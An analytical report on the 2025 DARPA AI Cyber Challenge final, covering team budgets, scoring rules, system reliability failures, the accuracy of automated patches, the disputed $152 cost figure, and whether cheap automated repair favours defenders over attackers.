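Trail of Bits (2025) published each team's spending after the awards, and Zhang and colleagues later gave matching figures. The percentages below are shares of the $85,000 computing budget and the $50,000 model budget. Fuzzing Brain is short for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain.

| Team | Computing | Models | Total | Score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
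| Team Atlanta | $73,900 (87%) | $29,400 (59%) | $103,300 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 (22%) | $21,100 (42%) | $39,600 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 (24%) | $11,500 (23%) | $31,800 | 210.7 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 (74%) | $12,200 (24%) | $75,400 | 153.7 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 (65%) | $2,900 (6%) | $57,800 | 135.9 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 (46%) | $1,100 (2%) | $39,800 | 105.0 | $379 |
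| Lacrosse | $7,100 (8%) | $631 (1%) | $7,700 | 9.6 | $806 |

The last row corrects what appears to be an addition error by Trail of Bits, which listed Lacrosse's total as $7,200 and its cost per point as $751. The seven totals add up to about $3,500 less than DARPA's $359,000, and nearly all of the difference is in model spending.

Five teams used less than a quarter of their model credits, for different reasons. 42-b3yond-6ug built its search for flaws around ordinary fuzzing and used language models only for supporting jobs, such as writing starting inputs. Shellphish's postmortem lists an incorrect setting for the model budget among the system's faults, so the team may have spent less than it intended.

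Theori and Trail of Bits spent the least per point, but teams had no reason to economize because they gained nothing from leftover money. First-place Team Atlanta scored 173 points more than second-place Trail of Bits and spent $63,700 more, or $367 for each extra point. The extra spending was easily worth it, since first prize was $1 million more than second. A low cost per point also doesn't show that a system was reliable.

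Theori lost second place because of inaccurate submissions. DARPA multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost almost none of its points if 90% of its submissions were correct, and 13% if only 40% were. Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

### Which systems stopped scoring

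Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains most of the gap in scores. The final had seven phases, one for each group of challenges, and Team Atlanta kept scoring through all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but Trail of Bits' score stopped rising after phase 3 and Theori's after phase 4. Lacrosse was largely inactive after the early phases.

The probable trigger for the trouble at both Trail of Bits and Theori was a Wireshark challenge in phase 3. The compiled files for each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 GB:

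47 × 20.9 GB ≈ 982 GB

This one challenge required about a terabyte of disk space, and a system could crash if it did not manage its disks carefully. Theori may also have failed to clean up after finishing phase 1 challenges, since its logs contain language-model activity on them during phase 3.

These explanations are educated guesses, because each system consisted of many programs running in parallel and the teams sent the organizers only some of their logs. The organizers and members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse helped write the study. Nobody from Trail of Bits or Theori did, although both teams discussed their systems with the people who wrote it.

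The cause is clearer for Lacrosse, which published its own postmortem. The computer running its main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the teams' designs, describes a central manager called Optimus Zero that tracked the whole system and assigned its tasks. When the scheduler failed, nothing was left to assign work to the other machines. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability, all for the same planted flaw.

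Team Atlanta avoided relying on any single component. According to its *Atlantis Infrastructure*, each challenge got its own manager on its own machine, so a crash in one challenge did not affect the others. The team also ran three bug-finding systems with deliberately different designs. The one with the most cautious design, which built programs without inserting tracking code, produced 73% of the team's proofs. In addition to DARPA's three exhibition rounds, the team held four test rounds of its own and prepared more than 50 practice challenges.

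Even so, a serious bug remained until the last day. Team Atlanta's patching program was not allowed to change harnesses, so it did not edit any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, the team found that the organizers' test server put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project directory, so the program could not patch anything. The team fixed the bug within an hour and later found that the real challenges did not use that name, so the bug might have been harmless.

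Three teams with less dramatic failures lost points too:

- 42-b3yond-6ug had a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. It had about 41 correct proofs, second only to Team Atlanta's 43, but only 4 patches that counted.
- Shellphish reported several system faults besides the wrong budget setting.
- Team Atlanta's system did nothing on the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, even though it kept signaling that it was running.

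The 42-b3yond-6ug bug probably lost more points than any of the others. Trail of Bits had correct patches for 19 of the 28 flaws it found and earned about 5.3 points for each patch. At the same rates, 42-b3yond-6ug would have had about 28 correct patches worth 148 points, instead of the 14.2 points it got. Its total would have been about 239, enough for second place.

Team Atlanta's failure on POI mattered much less. In the full scan of POI, five teams scored for proofs and none for patches, according to AIxCC's page *Arch Assembly Full*. They earned 24.2 points in all, or about 4.8 each. If Team Atlanta had done about as well, its final score would have been roughly 1% higher.

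The late phases also contained many easy points. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, three projects from phases 3 to 7, had 21 of the 63 planted flaws. The organizers made most of these flaws easy to find by fuzzing because they mainly wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates. On these flaws, a modest system that was still running could outscore a sophisticated one that had crashed.

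### Limits on disk, memory and time

No team reached either of its spending limits. Their systems ran out of disk space on particular machines, memory on one scheduler, and the time they allowed for a task. The budgets could have covered more disk and memory, but the system had to detect the shortage and order them. A terabyte of cloud storage costs roughly $100 a month, and Trail of Bits finished with $66,500 of its computing budget unspent.

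Extra time was harder to get. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw because its system had to handle dozens of challenges at once. Each build of Wireshark took eight minutes, so the system could fit only three into that limit, and it had to rebuild the program to test each attempted patch. One patching agent that Team Atlanta used in the final ran out of time on a Wireshark flaw during the contest but could fix it in the laboratory.

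Slow testing also affected the design of the patching system. Team Atlanta found that checking a patch in a large codebase could take minutes or hours, including more than ten minutes for the web server nginx. The team could have afforded far more calls to language models, but it built only six patching agents because it would have had to test every additional patch.

Some failures had nothing to do with resources. A system could find a crash and still fail to get credit for it:

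- One systemd flaw caused a crash only when the same input ran a second time. The organizers ran each proof 100 times by default, but systems that tried it once threw away valid proofs.
- A flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular error-detection tool. Several teams had included the tool, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
- Shadowsocks-libev had five similar flaws at different lines of one function. Some systems mistook them for a single flaw.

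Fixing these problems took someone who knew about the special case in advance. More fuzzing would not have helped, because the systems already had the right inputs or could easily produce them.

### Whether money was ample

The unspent budgets are weaker evidence than they appear, because the teams that stopped early might have spent much more if they had kept running. For a rough idea of how much, suppose that the seven phases were equally expensive, and that Trail of Bits spent all its money in the three phases before its score leveled off. At the same rate, a full run would have cost:

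models: $21,100 × 7/3 ≈ $49,200

computing: $18,500 × 7/3 ≈ $43,200

The model spending comes out just under the $50,000 limit. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the phases were not equal and the system may have kept spending after it stopped scoring. Still, a working Trail of Bits system would quite possibly have had to ration its model use by the end. The same calculation for Theori, with four phases out of seven, gives about $20,000 for models and $36,000 for computing, well within both budgets.

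Team Atlanta offers the best evidence about a system that kept running. It used 87% of its computing budget and sized the machines for two of its three bug-finding systems to fit the money available. With a larger budget it would have rented more computing power, but it might not have found more flaws.

Its model budget may also have been tighter than the total suggests. The team had planned how to divide the full $50,000 among providers and parts of its system, and enforced separate limits for each challenge and part:

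| Provider | Planned | Spent | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $21,900 | $20,000 | 91% |
| OpenAI | $20,100 | $6,600 | 33% |
| Google | $7,900 | $2,800 | 35% |

The team spent close to the planned amount on Anthropic's models but left most of the money for the other two providers unused. Some parts of the system may have hit their own limits even though the team finished with $20,600 in credits left. Dividing the money more flexibly might have helped more than a larger budget.

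Trail of Bits pointed out that the top two teams had spent the most on language models, and called the models "money well-spent". Across the seven teams, spending on models correlated strongly with score, at 0.92, compared with 0.56 for spending on computing. Without Team Atlanta, the correlations fall to 0.82 and 0.17.

But higher spending did not necessarily cause the higher scores. A system that runs longer makes more model calls and has more chances to score. Finding a flaw also leads to more spending, since the system then uses a model to write a patch. With only seven teams and no good record of how long each system worked properly, the effect of spending cannot be separated from the effect of staying in operation.

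A larger budget probably would not have helped with some of the remaining flaws. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had several planted flaws that made it hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer found an easy way to make the library hang, the fuzzer kept triggering the same flaw and could not reach the deeper ones. A system could have avoided this by temporarily patching the easy flaw, but none tried. Triggering two flaws in curl required inputs that had gone through several steps of encryption or scrambling, and language models made too many mistakes in those steps.

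The total budgets rarely limited the systems that DARPA tested. Trail of Bits is the main reason to doubt that the budgets would have been ample if all seven systems had worked to the end.

### What simple tools could do in the laboratory

After the final, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws to see which ones the finalists should have been able to find and fix. They did this because the contest results mix ability with reliability.

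The search for flaws used several copies of a fuzzer running in parallel, with 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a planted flaw. Each run lasted up to six hours and stopped early if it found every planted flaw in that harness. Each harness had three runs, and a flaw counted as found if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), including 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java.

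The three runs took 8,906 processor-hours in total. At an assumed $0.10 per hour, that is about $890, less than 1% of what the seven teams together spent on the final.

The researchers had an important advantage, because they knew which harnesses to test. A real system would have had to try them all. Counting each project's harnesses once for every scored challenge gives about 780, so a single run of up to six hours on all of them would have taken at most:

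780 × 16 × 6 = 74,880 processor-hours

At $0.10 per hour, this costs about $7,500, or 9% of one team's computing budget. Every team except Lacrosse spent more than twice that on computing. Teams could afford ordinary fuzzing of every program, provided that their systems could build all the programs and keep the fuzzers running.

The researchers tested repairs with two agents, which are programs that let a language model search through code and make changes over many steps. MultiRetrieval is a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both received the proof of each flaw, the error report and a record of what the flawed program was doing when it crashed. Each agent ran three times per flaw and could produce up to three patches per run. Two experts then checked any patch that passed the automatic tests.

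| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed, out of 63 | 31 | 33 |
| Cost of model calls | $222 | $120 |
| Cost per fixed flaw | $7.15 | $3.62 |

Together the agents fixed 36 different flaws. They used a model trained on data from before the contest, so it could not have learned the answers. The costs cover only the model calls. A person took about a week to check each agent's patches by hand, which would cost much more than $222.

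These tools did only part of a competitor's work. The fuzzer ran only on targets that contained a flaw, and the patching agents started with a working proof for every flaw. None of the tools had to handle several challenges at once, recognize duplicates, recover from a crash or decide when to submit. The experts also removed bad patches that a contest system might have submitted. The 34 flaws found and 33 fixed therefore can't be added together to get the score of a system costing $1,000.

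Comparing the laboratory tests with the contest results suggests that the finalists had real strengths as well as needless failures. Together, the finalists found 54 planted flaws, including 22 that the laboratory fuzzer missed. Of those 22, 15 were in challenges about a proposed code change, where a language model could read the change and work out what might be wrong. The finalists also fixed 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could fix. But they all failed to fix 9 flaws that a laboratory agent repaired for a few dollars.

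Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these simple tools reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. That seems plausible, given how many of the easy flaws came late, but most of the work that the finalists found difficult was making their systems reliable.

### The $152 figure

DARPA's results announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reported an average cost of about $152 "per competition task". Axios called this a sharp discount on what security teams currently pay, and Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) described it as significantly below the cost of human labor.

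Carney's slides define the $152 cost per "competition task" as the cost of each successful proof, patch, verdict on a bug report, or bundle, which links findings about the same flaw. A system could therefore count several successes for a single flaw. The figure is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, or of analyzing a whole program.

Even under this definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. Total spending of $359,000 at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions from all seven teams, leaving out duplicates. Applying each team's accuracy rates leaves about 430 that were correct. The cost depends heavily on which of these numbers goes into the calculation:

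| What is counted | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | 2,360 | $152 |
| All submissions except duplicates | 590 | $608 |
| Correct submissions except duplicates | 430 | $835 |
| Challenges given to teams (53 × 7) | 371 | $968 |
| Different flaws found (54 planted, 18 real) | 72 | $5,000 |
| Different flaws patched (43 planted, 11 real) | 54 | $6,600 |

DARPA did not say how many successes it counted. The gap most likely arose because DARPA counted duplicates. Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of one flaw would then make up about half of the 2,360 successes, even though the team earned fewer than 10 points. If so, the average fell sharply because a malfunctioning system kept reporting the same flaw.

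DARPA may instead have divided only the model spending. $82,000 at $152 each gives about 540 successes, which is closer to the number of submissions but still more than the 430 correct ones. The $152 appears in the slides alongside total spending, with no note that it leaves out computing, so duplicates seem the better explanation.

The cost of about $5,000 per flaw has the opposite problem, because it includes spending on seven systems that often found the same flaws, while a software company would normally run only one. Trail of Bits found 28 flaws and patched 19 for $39,600, which is about $1,400 per flaw found or $2,100 per flaw patched. Total spending per correct proof was between about $900 and $2,700 for every team but Lacrosse. These team figures are the closest to what running one system would have cost under contest conditions.

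Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws, up from 18 at the announcement, which lowers the combined cost from about $5,000 to $4,500 per flaw.

### The comparison with bug bounties

DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It said these can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* repeated the comparison. The comparison is poor because companies normally pay bounties for flaws that nobody has reported before. Under DARPA's definition, a success could be a correct verdict on someone else's report, or possibly another proof of a planted flaw that had already been proven.

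Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones that earn large bounties. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's maintainer judged the flaws planted in curl fairly straightforward and not deeply hidden, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. He suspected the real difficulty was the number of other possible problems the tools reported. Another AI tool had recently given him a list of more than 600 possible problems in curl. The $152 does not include the time someone must spend sorting through such lists.

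Of the flaws found in the contest, the previously unknown real ones are closest to what a bounty rewards. Dividing all the spending by the 18 that DARPA announced gives about $20,000 each, or about $14,400 each with the later count of 25. These figures overstate the cost of finding them, because much of the money went toward planted flaws. Still, the contest did not show that such a flaw can be found for $152.

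The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the systems. Each finalist won $2 million in the semifinal and then worked for another year. A bounty has to cover a researcher's training, tools and unsuccessful searches. But the finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so later users can run them without paying for that development. For them, the running cost is more relevant, plus the cost of installing the system and checking its results.

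Kathleen Fisher of DARPA more usefully compared the $152 with the time a person would need, calling it "super, super cheap." At an assumed $100 per hour, $152 pays for about an hour and a half of an engineer's work, and Trail of Bits' $2,100 per patched flaw pays for 21 hours. An engineer could easily need more than 21 hours to find, prove and fix an unknown flaw in an unfamiliar codebase, so the automated systems may well be cheaper even at the higher figure. Testing that would require giving people the same challenges and recording their hours, which DARPA did not do in the final.

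## What the 2025 final measured of defense, and what it left out of attack

DARPA's scoring rewarded repair more than discovery, so the 2025 final produced a good deal of evidence about how well automated systems fix software and much less about how well they attack it. No system had to turn a crash into a working attack, and none could attack a program that a rival had patched.

### How the points steered the teams

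DARPA gave each kind of submission a maximum value:

- 6 points for a patch
- 2 points for a proof of vulnerability
- 1 point for a correct verdict on a bug report
- up to 7 points for a bundle, which links findings about the same flaw

The first three values fell by as much as half if a system submitted late. The value of a bundle that contained both a proof and a patch depended on what those two were worth:

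bundle = 0.5 × (proof + patch) + b

Here b is 3 if the bundle also correctly includes one of the organizers' bug reports, and 0 if it includes none. A perfect bundle therefore earned 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. A bundle that linked a bug report to only a proof or only a patch earned 1 or 2 points.

An incorrect link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the largest possible loss as 7 points, but under DARPA's formula it appears to be 4, because b drops to 0 when any link is wrong.

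The table shows the most a system could earn for one flaw.

| What the system submits | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof only | 2 |
| Patch only | 6 |
| Proof and patch, not linked | 8 |
| Proof and patch, linked | 12 |
| Proof, patch and verdict on a bug report, all linked | 16 |

The organizers sent out only 13 bug reports, 5 of them false, so the usual maximum for a flaw was 12 points. A system that proved a flaw but went no further got 2. Zhang and colleagues explain the weights as estimates of how much developer time each submission saves. A proof confirms that there is a problem, but without a patch, developers still have to solve it.

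Across all seven teams, patches earned 42% of the points, bundles 26%, proofs 29% and verdicts 3%. All but one of the 99 bundles included a patch, so about two thirds of the points depended on patching. The ranking also depended on patching, since 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second instead of sixth if only proofs had counted.

### The penalty for wrong submissions

The accuracy multiplier that cost Theori second place has this form:

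multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

As before, r is the share of accurate submissions. The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for a mostly accurate system and steep for a very inaccurate one.

| r | Calculation | Multiplier | What remains of 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 − 0.1^4 | 0.9999 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5^4 | 0.9375 | 11.3 |
| 0.4 | 1 − 0.6^4 | 0.8704 | 10.4 |

Extra proofs of the same flaw did not affect r, and neither did patches that built but failed the program's functional tests. DARPA reasoned that real developers often revise a patch after a test fails. Extra patches for the same flaw counted as inaccurate, as did patches that failed to build or to stop the crash.

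DARPA meant the multiplier to discourage brute force, but guessing could still raise a team's score. Suppose a system has five candidate patches for a flaw, exactly one of which is right, but has no way to identify it. If it submits one at random and nothing else on that challenge, it earns 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points on average. If it submits all five, r is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.59 and it earns about 3.5 points. A maintainer would probably prefer the single patch, or none, to five patches of which four are wrong.

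### Finding against fixing

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Reported percentages for these results differ because DARPA changed the number of planted vulnerabilities after the awards.

| | DARPA's original figures | DARPA's corrected figures | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) | 54 (86%) |
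| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 11 | 12 |

Carney presented figures based on a total of 70 at the ceremony, and news coverage repeated them, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. DARPA later wrote in an editor's note that the competition's administrator had reviewed the total and found it was 63. The numbers of vulnerabilities found and patched did not change.

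DARPA's corrected announcement also says that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. This is a mistake. Teams patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of the 63 that were planted but 80% of the 54 that teams found.

In the 2024 semifinal, systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% then to 86% in the 2025 final, but the share of found flaws that were patched rose only from 68% to 80%. Most of the increase in patched flaws therefore came from finding more of them. This comparison is rough because the two events had different challenges, budgets and rules. In the semifinal, for example, a system could score for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw.

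The count of real flaws probably rose from 18 to 25 because of later analysis. Carney's slides marked the August 2025 figures as awaiting the end of disclosure, the process of telling maintainers privately about a flaw before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues worked from the full competition database the following year. They count seven more real flaws but only one more patch, which lowers the share patched from 61% to 48%.

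The systems were therefore a good deal worse at fixing real flaws than planted ones. Of the 18 real flaws, teams patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the 6 in C, although the maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed theirs. The sample is small, but the result matters because attackers target real flaws.

Some of the gap between finding and fixing flaws came from unreliable systems. Counting the nine planted flaws that only the laboratory agents fixed would raise the number fixed from 43 to 52 of 63.

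### How many patches were correct

Pooled totals count a flaw as fixed if any team fixed it, however many bad patches the teams also submitted. Zhang and colleagues report each team's accuracy. The numbers of correct patches below are calculated from their rates, and the last column covers penalties for every kind of submission.

| Team | Patches, excluding duplicates | Correct | Share correct | Points lost to inaccuracy |
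|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 84% | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79% | 0.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 32% | 7.2% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23% | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33% | 10.7% |
| All teams | 202 | 99 | 49% | |

About half of the patches were wrong. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of the wrong ones, and without those two teams, 82% of patches were correct. Both teams sent bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the teams generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. A maintainer using Fuzzing Brain's system would have had to read about four patches for each good one, yet the team lost only 8% of its points.

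Shellphish's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the team submitted only 11 patches and its system filtered them strictly. The filtering included running a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes.

The organizers could judge accuracy better than the systems could. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, they checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. A system had to rely on automatic checks, and Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests give an idea of how misleading those can be. Reviewers examined patches from two agents that had already built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests:

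| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

The totals of accepted patches match the numbers of flaws the agents fixed, so each patch here seems to correspond to one flaw. Reviewers found that Claude Code had fixed 52% of the 63 flaws, whereas the automatic checks alone would have suggested 84%.

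Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, with error rates of 16% and 21%, appear to have done much better than the laboratory agents. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested their patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticize the patch. The comparison with the laboratory agents is inexact because the teams' error rates include patches that failed to build or to stop a crash, while the reviewers saw only patches that had passed those checks.

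Both agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, describes tests of ten combinations of newer agents and models on 63 crashes from the final.

### Two ways to pass the tests and still be wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it also does what the developer's fix would do. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on telling the two apart, cites a 2015 finding that most plausible patches from automated repair tools were incorrect. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* states that a system can fully check only whether a patch is plausible.

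A patch can stop the crash without removing its cause. Several of the PDFBox flaws were endless loops, and the laboratory agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes, such as 10,000. The program no longer hangs on the test file, but the mistake that made the loop endless is still there, and a large legitimate file might now hit the limit.

The agents made a similar error with flaws in systemd and libexif. In both, a faulty function could leave the program using memory it had already freed. The agents patched one call to the function when they should have patched the function itself. Any other code that called the function would still have been exposed.

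A patch can also remove the flaw but change what the program does, as in two cases that the functional tests did not cover. One patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors along image edges. Another, for a Java library that unpacks compressed archives, was supposed to block links that pointed outside the destination folder. It rewrote the links as absolute paths, so a harmless link could break if someone later moved the folder.

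DARPA anticipated some of the crudest false repairs and banned them as unrealistic. For example, a program that releases the same piece of memory twice can crash, and a system could prevent this by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The program would then use more and more memory until it ran out.

The final also tested each patch against every team's proofs. If three teams had found different inputs that triggered a flaw, a patch had to stop all of them, along with the organizers' own. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the Fuzzing Brain team's paper, says that passing these checks and the functional tests gives "a degree of confidence" in a patch. How much confidence depended partly on luck, because a patch faced a harder test when its flaw had five known inputs than when it had one. Extra proofs also could not reveal whether a patch had damaged colors or broken links.

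### From a crash to a working attack

For the 2025 final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". In 2016, a proof had to demonstrate more than a crash, and many promising crashes never became working attacks.

An attacker in 2025 would have needed to take several more steps. A harness usually calls one part of a library directly, while a real application may check the input first or never use that part. The attacker must find a route through the application and then control the crash well enough to gain something from it. Modern operating systems have protections that make this harder. Some planted flaws could only make a program hang or run out of memory, so an attacker could use them to disrupt a service but not to take it over.

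The gap was probably smaller for some of the Java flaws. The 63 planted flaws included command injection, in which a program runs a command that an attacker has put in its input. An input that triggers such a flaw may already be close to a usable attack.

In his awards slides, Carney adapted a remark by the magician Teller to describe a vulnerability as a bug that someone has spent more time on than anyone would expect. No one had a reason to spend that time during the final, because a crash earned the full 2 points and a working attack earned nothing extra.

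### Patches without an opponent

Testing patches against every team's proofs only partly replaced testing them against a real opponent. The systems had produced those proofs by searching the original program, while an attacker would search the patched version for whatever the patch had missed.

This matters for incomplete repairs like the ones in systemd and libexif. An attacker who saw a new check in one place could look for other code that called the same faulty function. In 2016 rivals could download each patch and try this, although few seem to have made much use of it.

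Two of the 2025 teams did a little of this work on their own patches. Shellphish did five minutes of fuzzing, and Fuzzing Brain's system spent 25 seconds on each patch it had written without a proof. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems in a future contest could attack their competitors' patches.

Each team's whole $135,000 went toward a system that DARPA scored as a defender, and the published accounts do not separate the cost of finding flaws from the cost of fixing them. An attacker does not need to fix flaws but must build an attack after finding them, so the total is not a good estimate of either side's costs.

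### What the budgets did not have to cover

Every challenge came with source code and tools for building the program, and every scored challenge also had at least one harness. The 24 scored projects had 301 harnesses in total. Writing a harness takes some knowledge of the program, and a project without any would have to write some before it could use one of these systems in the same way.

These materials made finding vulnerabilities cheaper for anyone who used them. An attacker can usually download an open-source project's source code, and its harnesses if the project publishes them. For commercial software, the vendor normally has the source code and the attacker does not, so the results may be of little use for estimating what an attack on it would cost.

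The defender's largest omitted cost is probably expert review of the patches. At an assumed $100 per hour, the week that experts spent checking Claude Code's patches in the laboratory would cost $4,000. That is about $120 for each flaw correctly fixed, compared with $3.62 for the model calls. The experts were reviewing many patches to unfamiliar programs, so a project's own maintainer might be faster, but review would still cost far more than generating the patch.

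Users must then install the fix. The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the awards that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries, as CyberScoop reported. If most of that time goes into testing, scheduling and installing fixes, writing them faster will shorten it only slightly. In the meantime, a published patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

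### Whether cheap repair favors defenders

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge" in finding and patching vulnerabilities. In The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), Carney says the contest changed people's understanding of what automated repair can do. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, imagines every developer working with an AI security expert that gives advice as they write code. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H was more guarded, telling reporters that "maybe we can actually secure networks — maybe."

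They argue that cheap patches could fix flaws that would otherwise remain for years, because many open-source projects have few maintainers and little money. The finalists' systems are also free to use.

Timing may be an even better argument. Carney hopes developers will use these systems while writing software. If a system catches a flaw in a proposed change, the flawed version never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch. An attacker may be able to read the same proposed change but would have nothing to attack yet. The final gives this idea some support, since language models were particularly good at finding flaws in proposed changes.

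Attackers can use the same discovery tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the finalists' designs to generate attacks, or use the proofs of real flaws before users have installed a fix. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can skip the hardest parts of the defender's job, such as writing a patch that preserves every function of the program, getting a maintainer's approval or getting a hospital's permission to restart a server.

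Even a system with a high repair rate can leave a flaw for an attacker to exploit. As a rough illustration, suppose that automated tools can find k flaws in a program, and that a defender's system has probability p of correctly patching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it correctly patches all of them is p^k.

| Flaws that the tools can find | Planted flaws (80% patched) | Real flaws (48% patched) |
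|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 3 | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |

These figures favor the defender because they combine the results of seven systems. But they understate defense by leaving out human repairs, since a person can often fix a flaw that the system has found but failed to patch. They also count every remaining flaw as useful to an attacker, although many crashes never lead to a working attack.

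Zhang and colleagues respond to the concern about misuse by noting that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. They compare the systems to OSS-Fuzz, a long-running Google service that fuzzes open-source projects so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them. This is a reasonable case for releasing the systems, but it depends on defenders running them first and installing the fixes promptly, and the final didn't test whether they would do either.

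The optimists' narrower claim has good support. Automated systems found most of the planted flaws in large, real programs and fixed most of what they found, at a cost that could well be lower than an engineer's. The critics are right that the systems found more flaws than they fixed, especially among flaws that had not been planted. But the data do not show that attackers gain as much from these tools as defenders do, because nobody measured how often a system could turn the crashes it found into attacks or what that would cost.

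The systems found 13 real flaws that they did not patch. Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest for DARPA, and its partners reported these flaws privately to the maintainers, who normally have up to 90 days before the details become public. An attacker who found the same flaws could start work on an exploit immediately, but would have only a crash to build on.

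## Tests that vary the budget or measure attack and defense separately

All seven 2025 finalists released their systems, but these are hard to rerun with less money or newer models because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed after the contest. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, needed more than 20 Azure machines to analyze a new project. The reruns so far cover parts of these systems, and the evidence on attack comes from separate studies.

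### The winning system on one machine

In *OSS-CRS* (2026), Chin, Kim and colleagues, several of whom had helped build Atlantis, moved its three bug-finding parts onto a framework that runs on a single server. The move took about eight person-days and left out some components, including one that had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

They then searched eight live open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Each search had 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory, up to 24 hours and up to $50 for language models. The searches found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed a fourth and not yet replied about the other six.

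Assuming one search per project and $0.10 per core-hour, the most this could have cost is:

models: 8 × $50 = $400

computing: 8 × 16 × 24 × $0.10 ≈ $307

The searches cost about $71 per bug. In the 2025 final, total spending came to about $20,000 for each of the 18 real flaws DARPA announced, though that included work on planted flaws. The $71 leaves out labor. At $100 per hour, the eight days of adaptation would cost $6,400, nine times as much as the searches, though nobody has to repeat that work for the next project. People also reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers.

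Chin and colleagues tested only one budget, $50 of model credits and one server. That was enough to find ten new bugs, but the results don't show whether $25 would have found the same ten or $500 would have found twenty. The test also had no attacker, and attackers and defenders both have to pay to find bugs, so the results don't measure attack and defense separately.

### New models in the 2025 patching systems

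*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the patching parts of the top three 2025 systems, running 2026 models, with eight combinations of general-purpose coding agents and models.

The test had 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, all based on real flaws with published fixes that a model might have memorized. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' patches. Shen and colleagues therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, after which almost no patches matched. They also chose only flaws whose proper fix was outside the functions named in the crash report. These flaws were harder than average, so the success rates can't be compared with those from the 2025 final.

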